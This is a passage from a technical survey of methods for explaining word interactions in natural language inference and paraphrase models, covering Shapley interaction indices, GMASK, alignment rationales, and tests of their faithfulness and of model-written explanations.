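Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²p(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes. In the earlier formula p = 0.70 + 0.04g + 0.08b + 0.14gb, it is 0.14 everywhere. The average of αβ is 0.25, so the method gives the pair 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035 in each direction, or 0.07 in total. The other half of the interaction goes into the terms that pair each word with itself, which come to 0.075 for "guitar" and 0.115 for "banjo". The four terms add up to 0.26. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists this additive property for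 Integrated Hessians but not for the Shapley interaction index.

The method requires the model's weights and a lot of computation. Fifteen words with 768 numbers each give 11,520 input values and about 133 million second derivatives. The score for one pair of words combines 589,824 of these derivatives, and as with Integrated Gradients, the researcher has to decide how to combine them. *SmoothHess* (2023), which estimates second derivatives of a smoothed version of the network, describes quadratic growth in time and memory as a common problem for interaction methods.

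The next table shows how different the numbers can be even when every method works perfectly. It assumes that only "guitar" and "banjo" vary.

| Method | Score for the pair | What the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| Four-run difference | 0.14 | the interaction |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.14 | the interaction, averaged over contexts |
| Group ablation, Archipelago | 0.26 | the interaction and both separate effects |
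| Bivariate Shapley | 0.09 and 0.11 | one word's effect given the other |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.035 in each direction | half of the interaction in total |

Comparing the size of interactions across papers is useful only if the papers use the same method. Comparing rankings of word pairs is safer, though group ablation may rank a pair highly only because one of its words is important.

### Why adjacent words are not enough

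Some methods combine only neighbouring words. They work well for phrases like "never fails" in a film review, where single-word methods can count both words as positive without detecting the double negative. Jumelet and Zuidema note that methods based on contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contributions of chosen words, allow only contiguous groups of words. Hierarchical methods that build words into phrases and then sentences have a similar limit.

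Models like BERT receive the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, so a contiguous group of words can span both texts. But the only words that are adjacent across the boundary are "stage" and "a", and the shortest group that contains both "guitar" and "banjo" is "guitar on stage a man playing banjo". That group's score also includes the effect of words like "stage" and the second "playing", so we can't tell from it whether the two instruments influenced the answer.

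### Links and spans from attention

A transformer's attention weights already connect pairs of words, so a simple method is to read off the weights between the two texts. A large weight shows that one word drew on another, but not that this affected the answer. Layer-wise attention attribution, which *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) introduced for reading comprehension, addresses this with gradients:

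ATTR(A) = A × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

A is the table of attention weights in one layer, and F is the model's output. The calculation scales that layer's weights from zero to their actual values while the other layers compute theirs as usual. An earlier method scaled all layers at once, which can distort the gradients because attention in the higher layers depends on the lower ones. Adding the results over all layers and heads gives one score per word pair.

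This measures the contribution of a connection, which is not quite the same as an interaction. Information about "guitar" could reach "banjo" through a third token, such as the separator between the texts. The two words would then interact strongly even if their direct connection had a low score.

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, go from words to phrases. In "two women are running" and "two men are walking", people would naturally compare "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". Their method finds such pairs of spans as follows:

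1. Take the attention weights from the model's top layer and choose one head. One way is to pick the head whose part of the final representation contributes most to the predicted label. The other is to freeze the model, train a new classifier with a weight for each head, and pick the head with the largest weight.
2. Build a graph whose nodes are the tokens, keeping only links between the two texts.
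3. Run the Louvain algorithm, a fast method for finding communities in large networks, to divide the graph into groups of closely linked tokens.
4. Join neighbouring tokens in each group into spans, and pair the spans from one text with those from the other.
5. Score each pair of spans by adding up the links between them.

Adding up the word-pair scores favours long spans. Sun and colleagues average them instead, and apply Louvain to plain attention, Bivariate Shapley and layer-wise attention attribution scores. In each case, the spans can be only as good as the word-pair scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also warn that a span may start or end in the middle of a phrase. The method does not label the relation between the spans, so it does not distinguish opposites from synonyms.

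### The cost of scoring all pairs

Chen and colleagues reject scoring every pair of words because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. This is not much of an obstacle for short sentences. The two texts in the guitar example have 8 and 7 words, which gives 56 pairs with one word from each text. Measuring all their interactions in the original context takes 72 runs: one on the full input, 15 with one word missing and 56 with two missing. Two MRPC sentences of 22 words each would need 529 runs, which is still manageable. A 500-word film review, however, has 124,750 possible pairs.

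On short texts, most of the computation goes into averaging over contexts. An exact Shapley interaction index for the guitar pair needs the same 32,768 versions of the input as exact Shapley values. Older software for these indices becomes impractical at about 20 words or tokens, and Thies and colleagues point out that it tends to be either fast or accurate. SHAP-IQ is fast, but its estimates vary a lot between samples, while KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs many runs.

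Since 2025, researchers have found ways to use far fewer runs:

- **SPEX** assumes that only a few interactions matter. It masks words in patterns that mix the interactions together in a known way, then uses an error-correcting code to work out which ones produced the results. Kang and colleagues use it on inputs of about 1,000 words or other parts.
- **ProxySPEX** masks words at random and trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks. It then reads the interactions off the trees. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions of the model's output.
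- **ProxySHAP**, from Thies and colleagues, also uses trees, but calculates the interactions in them exactly and much faster. It can then use the same runs to estimate what the trees missed and add a correction.

SPEX offers little for a short NLI pair. At its published settings it would need about 15,000 runs for 15 words, nearly half of all possible versions. The budgets that Butler and colleagues tried for ProxySPEX would come to between about 120 and 470 runs. For ProxySHAP, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, which covers most SNLI pairs but not most MRPC pairs. On 54 datasets of many kinds, its estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ. (An error here is a distance from the exact index, so it says nothing about whether the index is the right explanation.)

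The tree methods may have a weakness on paraphrase pairs. Butler and colleagues rely on the finding that important interactions usually come with important effects for smaller subsets of the same words. They checked this on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captioning, where it held more than 80% of the time. The "helmets" example does not fit this pattern. Deleting "helmets" from one question has no effect when averaged over whether the other question still contains it, so nothing would lead a tree that picks one word at a time to start with either copy. Real models will rarely be this symmetrical, but comparing two texts for a match is close to the worst case for these methods. Butler and colleagues did not test them on any NLI or paraphrase dataset.

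Another way to save time is to consider only a few promising words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) does this and reports 30 to 50 seconds per input. This risks missing words that matter only in combination, because the first selection uses single-word scores. Leave-one-out would give both "nobody" and "sleeping" a score of zero and drop them before their interaction could be measured.

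Interaction terms can also help estimate single-word scores. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds them to KernelSHAP's linear model so that interactions do not distort the Shapley values, but its main output is still one number per word.

### GMASK

Chen and colleagues designed GMASK to take account of related words in the two texts without scoring every pair. It learns to divide the words into groups and to find a group that is enough for the model's answer:

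1. **Preselect words.** Run IMASK and keep the ten highest-scoring words. If k₁ of them are in the first text and k₂ in the second, set the number of groups to t = min(k₁, k₂).
2. **Set equal starting probabilities.** Each word i has a probability φᵢ(g) of belonging to group g, and each group has a probability ψ(g) of being the chosen one. All start at 1/t.
3. **Sample.** Assign every word to a group and pick one group according to these probabilities. Keep the vectors of the words in that group and multiply the others by zero.
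4. **Run the model and calculate the loss.** The loss is L = cross-entropy − γ₁(H₁ + H₂) + γ₂H_G. The cross-entropy is low when the model still gives its original label. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of how the words of each text are spread over the groups, and H_G is the entropy of the group probabilities.
5. **Adjust the probabilities and repeat.** Chen and colleagues draw between 100 and 1,000 samples and train for up to 100 epochs, with γ₁ = 10 and γ₂ = 1.
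6. **Calculate the word weights.** The weight of word i is θᵢ = Σ φᵢ(g) × ψ(g), summed over the groups.

Entropy is high when a distribution is even and low when it is concentrated. The term with H₁ and H₂ therefore rewards spreading each text's words evenly over the groups, so that groups contain words from both texts. The term with H_G rewards concentrating importance on one or a few groups.

Like IMASK, GMASK needs a smooth approximation of its all-or-nothing choices during training. It uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. Gradients can pass through this calculation, and a temperature setting controls how close the largest share is to 1.

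Suppose training ends with two groups whose importance, in invented numbers, is 0.7 and 0.3. "Banjo" belongs to the more important group with probability 0.9, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. "Guitar" belongs to that group with probability 0.8 and "man" with probability 0.1, so their weights are 0.62 and 0.34. The real example from Chen and colleagues has four groups, with "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in the two most important ones and "man" and "a" in the others.

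The output is again one number per word, not an interaction score for "guitar" and "banjo". A researcher could calculate how likely the two words are to be in the same group, but this would not be an interaction score either, because the training rewards any group that preserves the label, whether its words depend on each other, contribute separately or are interchangeable. The weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot distinguish the guitar pattern from the "nobody" and "sleeping" pattern.

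The loss also favours mixed groups regardless of how the model works. Even if a model ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" because of "floor", the loss rewards putting premise words in the same group as "floor". The number of groups can also be a problem. If IMASK selects nine words from the hypothesis and one from the premise, there is only one group and every preselected word gets a weight of 1. If it selects all ten from the hypothesis, the formula gives zero groups.

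On e-SNLI, GMASK took about 43 seconds per example with BERT and 11 with the decomposable attention model. A simple way to score each pair would be to measure the interactions between the ten preselected words directly. At most 25 pairs have one word in each text, so this would need no more than 36 runs.

### Alignment rationales

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference*, look for a small set of links between the texts that is enough for the model's answer. Their method, AREC, leaves every word in place and switches off attention between words. A table Z has a row for each premise word and a column for each hypothesis word, with 1 for a link that stays and 0 for one that goes. The method looks for the Z that minimizes

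λ₀L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ is the distance between the model's raw class scores before and after masking. Keeping this distance small is a stricter requirement than keeping the same label. L₁ is the number of links kept. L₂ counts the two-by-two squares in the table with exactly three links, which occur where a block of links has an irregular shape. Penalizing these squares favours rectangular blocks, which connect one phrase to another.

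The guitar pair has 56 possible links, which gives 2⁵⁶ possible tables, far too many to try. AREC therefore treats each entry as a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between (the HardConcrete distribution) and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. It sets λ₀ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.15 times the share of sampled tables that preserve the label. This keeps the penalty for extra links small until the model predicts the same label after masking.

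In one example, the premise is "Passengers in a rusty yellow car driving down the street" and the hypothesis is "People walk through a store". The rationale links "People" with "Passengers", "walk through" with "car driving", and "store" with "street". This is much easier to read than a table of 56 or more numbers, though it gives no measure of how much each link matters. (The learned probabilities do provide a ranking.)

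An alignment rationale can also show that a model did not compare the two texts. If the decomposable attention model answers "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "nobody", it can give the same answer with every link switched off, so the best rationale is empty, a result GMASK could not produce.

The conclusion is less secure for BERT. AREC applies the same mask in every layer and head, but it masks only direct attention between premise words and hypothesis words. The special tokens at the start and between the texts can still attend to both texts and carry information from one to the other. An empty rationale would therefore show only that the model could make its prediction without direct attention between the texts, and the model might still have used the premise.

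### An application to metaphor

In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) used interactions to study how language models handle metaphors. Their dataset has 1,500 pairs with a metaphor in the hypothesis, such as "The faculty meeting was a war" for the premise "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive". Each pair is labeled either entailment or contradiction. To each pair they added a source domain (in this example, conflict or violence), a target domain (discussion or negotiation) and a written explanation of the label. They then tested five models with different combinations of these additions in the prompt.

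To keep exact calculation possible, the researchers divided the texts into phrases instead of words and allowed at most nine phrases per pair. With the three additions, each input has at most 12 parts, which gives at most 4,096 versions. Even so, about 172 pairs took some 40 hours on an A100, a large data-centre GPU. That is about 14 minutes per pair, so they limited the analysis to 690 pairs and the two smallest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3B.

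In the two examples that Sengupta and colleagues discuss in detail, the single parts favoured the wrong label and the interactions reversed this. "A war" and its source domain had high scores. They take this as evidence that Mistral connects the two domains much as humans do when reasoning about metaphors. The scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because the model could get the same answer by matching "violence" in the added text with "aggressive" in the premise, without interpreting the metaphor.

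They also calculated interactions between the three additions, using the F1 score over the whole dataset as f. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral had an F1 score of 0.632 with no additions, 0.681 with the target domain, 0.839 with the explanation and 0.833 with both. Applying the four-run formula to these published scores gives an interaction of 0.833 − 0.681 − 0.839 + 0.632 = −0.055, so the target domain and the explanation are partly redundant. Mistral scored 0.547 with the source domain and 0.803 with the source domain and the explanation, which gives an interaction of 0.803 − 0.547 − 0.839 + 0.632 = 0.049. Adding the source domain lowers the score by 0.085 without the explanation and by 0.036 with it.

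Adding all three gave 0.845, barely better than adding the explanation alone. The explanations come close to stating the label. For example, the explanation for a contradiction between a car that "took an U-turn" and a car that "pummeled the toy" defines the two actions and contrasts them. Most of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model the answer in other words.

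## Testing interactions against word-level baselines

Interaction methods usually need more computation than word-level methods, so they should give better explanations. GMASK, which groups words from both texts, is a good example because Chen and colleagues tested it on three paraphrase datasets and e-SNLI.

### The GMASK experiment

Chen and colleagues trained the decomposable attention model and BERT on e-SNLI, Quora, QQP and MRPC. BERT's accuracy ranged from 83.7% on MRPC to 90.5% on Quora. The decomposable attention model reached 85% to 87% on the three large datasets but only 68.3% on MRPC. The researchers explained each model's answers on 2,000 random test pairs from each large dataset and on all 1,725 from MRPC. They compared GMASK with LIME, L2X, IBA and IMASK, which all score words individually. The table shows AOPC when up to ten words are removed (higher is better).

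| Model and dataset | LIME | L2X | IBA | IMASK | GMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.221 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| BERT, Quora | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.199 | 0.232 | 0.309 |
| BERT, QQP | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.181 |
| BERT, MRPC | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Decomposable attention, e-SNLI | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.354 | 0.324 | 0.361 |
| Decomposable attention, Quora | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
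| Decomposable attention, QQP | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Decomposable attention, MRPC | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.091 |

GMASK ranks first in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With BERT, it is well ahead on the paraphrase datasets but beats L2X by only 0.009 on e-SNLI, and the published scores have no error bars. With the decomposable attention model, it leads narrowly on e-SNLI and Quora but trails IBA on QQP and MRPC.

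Chen and colleagues take the large margins for BERT as a sign that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words. The results for the decomposable attention model make this doubtful. That model connects the two texts only through match scores between their words, so a method that finds related words should have its biggest advantage there, but it has almost no advantage.

### Where the gain comes from

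IMASK is the most informative baseline, because GMASK starts from IMASK's ten highest-scoring words and only reorders them. AOPC also removes ten words, so both methods should have removed the same words by the tenth step, and the difference in AOPC must come from the first nine. GMASK's order is clearly better, since for BERT on Quora the gap between IMASK's 0.232 and GMASK's 0.309 amounts to an extra fall in probability of about 0.09 at each of those nine steps.

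However, the grouping may not be the reason for the improvement. GMASK gives the ten words a second round of training, and with BERT it takes about 70 times as long per pair as IMASK. One control could run IMASK again on the same ten words for the same amount of time. Another could keep GMASK but drop the part of its loss that spreads each text's words over the groups. If AOPC stayed the same, the improvement would not be due to links between the texts.

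GMASK is trained in part to find words that preserve the model's label, which is what post-hoc accuracy measures. Its high post-hoc accuracy therefore partly shows that the training worked. L2X, IBA and IMASK have similar objectives, so LIME is the only baseline at a clear disadvantage. AOPC is better evidence because none of the five methods trains on it directly.

GMASK has the highest degradation score in all eight cases. With BERT the margins are large, such as 0.726 against IMASK's 0.303 on Quora. But the degradation test removes every word and GMASK assigns weights to only ten, so the result also depends on the order in which the test removes the remaining words.

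### The MRPC results

With the decomposable attention model on MRPC, all five methods had extremely high post-hoc accuracy, and degradation scores went as high as 2.79.

Chen and colleagues argue that any random words could lead the model to a wrong prediction, which would match the original prediction because that was wrong too. This would not produce high post-hoc accuracy, because the original prediction was right for 68.3% of the pairs. If the selected words always led to a wrong answer, the new label would differ from the original on all of those pairs, and post-hoc accuracy would be about 32%. If they led to random answers, it would be about 50%.

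A model that answers "paraphrase" almost regardless of the input would explain the result much better. The degradation scores fit this explanation because their formula divides by the difference between the model's average probability on full inputs and on empty ones, which would be tiny for such a model. If the two removal curves were 0.15 apart on average, a score of 2.79 would imply a divisor of only about 0.05. All five methods share this divisor, so their ranking is still valid, but the gaps between them look much larger than they are. GMASK's lead over IBA, 2.790 against 2.775, would be less than 0.001 in probability. Reporting how often the model answers "paraphrase" and the post-hoc accuracy of randomly chosen words would settle whether this explanation is correct.

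### The missing rivals

The comparison included no other interaction method. Chen and colleagues considered it too slow to score every pair of words, but speed is much less of a problem once IMASK has cut the input to ten words. That is also small enough for the older interaction indices, which Kang and colleagues point out work only for small inputs. An exact index for ten words needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the model, and GMASK's own training can easily use more than that.

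The AOPC comparison also has no random baseline. It supports the claim that GMASK ranks words better than four word-level methods on BERT. It is unknown whether GMASK finds related words better than a simple interaction score would. Such gaps were common at the time, and in 2023 Jumelet and Zuidema still described the faithfulness of interaction methods for language as underexplored.

### Comparing equal numbers of words

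GMASK produces one weight per word, so it can be scored with AOPC like any word-level method. Methods that produce pairs of words or phrases have an unfair advantage on comprehensiveness, because their top item contains more words (four in the case of "two women" paired with "two men").

One remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens removed, but this tends to overcorrect. Suppose deleting "men" lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.40 and deleting "two men" lowers it by 0.42. The per-token scores are 0.40 and 0.21, so the longer phrase scores about half as high even though deleting it has the larger effect.

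Sun and colleagues instead remove the same number of tokens for every type of explanation, as many as there are in the top three span pairs (a span is a run of neighbouring words). Their twelve comparisons use BERT and BART on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Each type of explanation has three versions, based on Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients.

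Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven of the twelve comparisons and token pairs in the other five, so span pairs never came first. On sufficiency, span pairs led in seven and single tokens in three. If the winner of each comparison were random, a given type of explanation would have about a 7% chance of winning at least seven and a less than 1% chance of winning none. The failure of span pairs on comprehensiveness is therefore a more reliable finding than their lead on sufficiency.

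The sufficiency result also looks less impressive when compared with the random baseline. Single tokens consistently beat it, but span pairs and token pairs did not reliably beat it on FEVER. Sun and colleagues suggest that FEVER's longer inputs cause this.

The matching may also be incomplete. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers add one item at a time until they reach the shared total, then average the results over all the steps. If three span pairs contain four tokens each, the steps cover 4, 8 and 12 tokens, an average of 8. For single tokens, the steps cover 1 to 12 tokens, an average of 6.5. Single tokens would then have scored best on comprehensiveness even though fewer tokens were removed on average, and the span pairs' lead on sufficiency might come partly from keeping more tokens. Comparing all three types only at 4, 8 and 12 tokens would fix this.

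(Anyone who reuses these numbers should also check their direction. The paper's formula for sufficiency counts preserved labels, so higher should be better, but the charts in the appendix say that lower is better.)

### Helping another model predict the answer

Sun and colleagues also measured simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the original model's answers. They trained a second model of the same type to predict the original model's labels, with and without the explanations in its input. Span pairs helped most in nine of the twelve cases by their count, and raised F1 by up to 7.9 points.

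That best result came from BART on SNLI with Shapley scores, where F1 rose from 79.9 to 87.8. But single tokens raised it to 88.2 in the same test.

The results also depend on how the highlighted words are marked. In the main experiment, symbols around the words show their rank. When the researchers listed the words after the text instead, span pairs led in all six cases with BART but in only two of six with BERT. These gains also don't show that the first model compared the phrases. The methods choose which words to highlight after the model has made its prediction, so the choice itself can contain clues about the label.

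Some indirect evidence suggests that interactions contain useful information on NLI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes experiments in which models received highlights as cues for writing their own explanations. On e-SNLI, token pairs and span pairs improved the faithfulness of the written explanations more than single tokens did. Single tokens worked best on a task where the model chooses the more sensible of two statements, which may depend less on comparing parts of the input.

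### Relations that people mark

Another approach is to start from links that people consider important and test whether models depend on them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues built the SpanEx dataset for this purpose, with 7,071 examples, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER. For each example, three professional annotators connected phrases in the two texts and labeled each connection as a synonym, an antonym, or a hypernym (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"). They also marked the smallest words or phrases within those phrases that still had such a relation.

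The researchers then removed the marked phrases from the inputs of six models (four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa). They compared the results with two baselines. Random Phrase picks a phrase at random from each text, while Part Phrase keeps one of the phrases people marked and picks its partner at random. The table shows the average comprehensiveness per removed token for the longer phrases in SNLI (higher is better).

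| Label | Marked relation | Marked phrases | Part Phrase | Random Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | antonym | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral | premise phrase is more general | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment | hypothesis phrase is more general | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment | synonym | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

Antonyms mattered most for contradictions. The shortest antonyms, such as "running" and "walking", scored 0.215, while short synonyms in the same contradictions scored 0.009. Models also depended more on relations that all three annotators had marked. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models share human tendencies on these tasks.

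The annotation rules make this conclusion a little less surprising. Annotators saw the correct label, had to mark at least one antonym in every contradiction, and could not mark antonyms anywhere else. "Antonym" in SpanEx therefore means something close to "the pair of phrases that explains this contradiction".

The high score for antonyms could also come from one word. If "sleeping" in the hypothesis is a shortcut to contradiction, removing "running" from the premise and "sleeping" from the hypothesis will lower the probability of contradiction even if the model ignores the premise. The Part Phrase scores in the table don't rule this out, because they come from keeping the marked phrase in the premise and choosing the hypothesis phrase at random. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also kept the marked phrase in the hypothesis and chose the premise phrase at random. They found similar trends, which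 makes a pure shortcut less likely.

For entailment, the marked phrases did worse than random ones, which may well be because the models do compare the texts. In one example, the premise says that all workers joined for a French dinner and the hypothesis says that all workers joined for a dinner. Removing "French dinner" from the premise and "dinner" from the hypothesis leaves two identical fragments, which still support the label "entailment". Removing "French dinner" from the premise and, say, "all workers" from the hypothesis leaves a dinner that the premise no longer mentions. A model that matches words across the texts should react more strongly to the second change, so comprehensiveness gives the better score to the wrong pair.

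Ray Choudhury and colleagues automatically extracted pairs of spans from attention weights. The top three pairs had much higher post-hoc accuracy than the baselines and slightly better sufficiency, but much worse comprehensiveness. Some pairs look sensible, such as "one tan girl" with "a boy" for a contradiction, but others don't, such as "feeling" with "is". The researchers also reject "hand" with "together" for a couple who walk hand in hand, although holding hands seems a decent reason to think they are walking together.

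### The same words with different links

One explanation of the guitar pair might link "guitar" to "banjo" and "stage" to "floor", while another links "guitar" to "floor" and "stage" to "banjo". The second makes little sense as an account of the contradiction. But both explanations get the same comprehensiveness score, because removing both links deletes the same four words, and the same sufficiency score, because keeping only those links leaves the same four words. These scores test whether the words matter but don't test whether they are paired sensibly.

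This applies to every removal score in this section. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison flattens interactions into sets of tokens, and Sun writes in the thesis that one limit of removal tests is that they may cover only one kind of dependence.

In their comparison with human annotations for BERT on SNLI, span pairs from attention scored 78.3 for marking the same words as people, barely above the random baseline's 77.0, but 57.4 for connecting them in the same way, against 33.8 for random. This comparison measures plausibility, but there is no reason a faithfulness test should not check the connections too.

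### Testing the link by swapping partners

A simple test is to keep the words and change their partners. For the guitar pair, it needs four runs of the model, each with one word missing from each text:

link score = p(without "guitar" and "banjo") + p(without "stage" and "floor") − p(without "guitar" and "floor") − p(without "stage" and "banjo")

The score equals the total interaction of the two claimed pairs minus the total interaction of the two swapped pairs. Each word occurs once in the claimed pairs and once in the swapped pairs, so the effects of the single words cancel out, as does the model's answer on the full input. A positive score means the words interact more in the claimed pairs than in the swapped ones.

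To continue the earlier invented example, the probability of contradiction is 0.70 without "guitar" and "banjo" and 0.60 without "stage" and "floor". In both cases one contrast between the sentences is still intact. Suppose it is 0.35 without "guitar" and "floor" and 0.40 without "stage" and "banjo", because these deletions break both contrasts. The link score is then 1.30 − 0.75 = 0.55. If the model only added up evidence from separate words, the score would be zero. (As with other interaction scores, it is safer to calculate it in log-odds.)

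The test compares inputs that have the same number of words removed and one gap in each text, so much of the damage to the sentences should cancel out. With more than two links, a researcher can average over many ways of swapping the partners. A score near zero is ambiguous. If "nobody" in the hypothesis is enough for the model to answer "contradiction", removing any of the linked words may have no effect, even though the model might use the links in other sentences.

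### Testing the link with complete sentences

Replacing words avoids the gaps altogether. Chen and colleagues show an example in which the decomposable attention model labels these two questions as paraphrases: "who are some famous nihilists?" and "what would a nihilistic president do to the us?" One possible reason is that the model matches "nihilists" with "nihilistic". A researcher could test this as follows:

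1. Write a second version of each question with "pacifists" and "pacifistic".
2. Run the model on all four combinations of the questions.
3. Subtract the average probability of "paraphrase" for the two mismatched combinations from the average for the two matched ones.

Each version of each question occurs once in a matched combination and once in a mismatched one, so a preference for a particular word cancels out. None of the four combinations is a paraphrase, so the correct answer never changes. If the model's answer depends on whether the words match, the difference between matched and mismatched combinations will be clearly above zero.

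This is harder to do for the guitar pair. Changing "banjo" to "guitar" leaves the contrast between "stage" and "floor", which may be enough for the model to keep predicting "contradiction". The researcher would first need to give both sentences the same location, and would then be testing a different input from the one the explanation was for.

### Swapping the model's internal values

If the model's weights are available, a researcher can test the link inside the network. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces a dataset for this called MoNLI. The two sentences in each of its 2,678 pairs differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both reverses the direction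 of entailment.

BERT trained on SNLI correctly labeled 94.4% of MoNLI pairs without "not", but only 2.2% of those with it. It apparently used the relation between the substituted word and the original but ignored the effect of "not". After further training on pairs with "not", its accuracy on such pairs in the test set rose to 90.0%, even though the test set used different substituted words.

Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the trained model follows a simple procedure: find the relation between the two words, and reverse it if the sentences contain "not". An internal swap can test this:

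1. Choose a place in the network that might store the relation between the words.
2. Run the model on another pair in which the relation goes the other way, and record the values at that place.
3. Run the model on the original pair, but replace its values there with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts.

If the original pair goes from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers", the correct answer is entailment. Inserting the opposite relation should change it to neutral. Geiger and colleagues found that BERT behaved like the procedure on large subsets of MoNLI, but not all of it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to relations between whole phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences.

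Even a perfect result on this test can be misleading. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a more flexible version that learns which combinations of internal values to swap. On an NLI task of the same kind, the model's answers changed as predicted in 100% of the swaps. But the researchers could split the supposed representation of the relation into two parts, one for each word. The model was storing the identities of the two words there and had not yet computed how they were related.

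Even with that finding, the model's answer still depends on the two words together. The sentences were otherwise identical and the model solved the task perfectly, so it must have combined the words somewhere. The finding does rule out the stronger claim that the model had already computed "dog entails mammal" at the place where the swap happened. Linking "guitar" to "banjo" in an explanation usually implies only that the answer depends on both words together, and changing the input is enough to test that.

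## Testing explanations that the model writes itself

If someone asks a chat model why the guitar pair is a contradiction, it will probably write that a man playing a guitar is not playing a banjo. It might write the same sentence if it had chosen the label because of the word "floor". Deletion tests can't directly distinguish these cases, because a free-text explanation doesn't score or mark words in the input and often uses words that aren't in it. Most tests of such explanations change the input and check whether the explanation changes to match the answer.

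### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a simple test of this kind:

1. Give the model a pair of texts and record its label.
2. Insert a word into one of the texts and record the new label and the new explanation.
3. If the label has changed, look for the inserted word in the new explanation. If the word is missing, count the explanation as unfaithful.

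The inserted word is the only difference between the two inputs, so it must have caused the change.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI. In the premise, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man could be sweeping inside a building. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The second explanation did not mention "greyish". It sounds sensible and supports the correct label, but the man was sweeping the ground in both versions, so the sweeping alone cannot explain why the answer changed.

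An explanation can also be poorly reasoned and still name the word that shifted the model's prediction. In an example from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), the premise describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted 0.7 of Llama 2 70B's probability between labels. The model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This doesn't follow, since a thin horse can be happy, but the explanation does name the inserted word.

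Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on T5 models that they had trained to produce both labels and explanations. They inserted words in two ways. One was to put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other was to use a second T5 model, the editor, which had learned to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. Both methods tried four candidates at each of four positions. On e-SNLI, random words changed the label for 35% to 39% of the test pairs, and the editor did so for 50% to 60%. The new explanation left out the inserted text in 54% to 60% of the random cases and 41% to 53% of the editor's. With both methods combined, the researchers found an unmentioned cause for 31% to 37% of all test pairs. (They also read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so a simple word search was good enough.)

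These percentages don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. A search with more words and positions would probably find more failures, and a failure shows only that the explanation left out this one cause. The researchers also concede that an inserted word might work indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text. In that case, an explanation that names the other part would be at least partly right.

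For sentence pairs, it also matters whether the inserted word changes the correct label. In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis changes from "a tall person in a suit" to "a tall person in a blue suit". The correct label becomes "contradiction", so a good model should change its answer, and the obvious explanation is the colour. The T5 model changed its answer but explained that a man is not a tall person. "Greyish" has nothing to do with being outdoors, so it is a harder test, of whether the model reports the influence of an irrelevant word. Averaging results over both kinds of insertion hides this difference. On paraphrase pairs, adding an adjective to only one question would usually change the correct label, which makes it the easier kind of test.

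### An explanation that mentions everything

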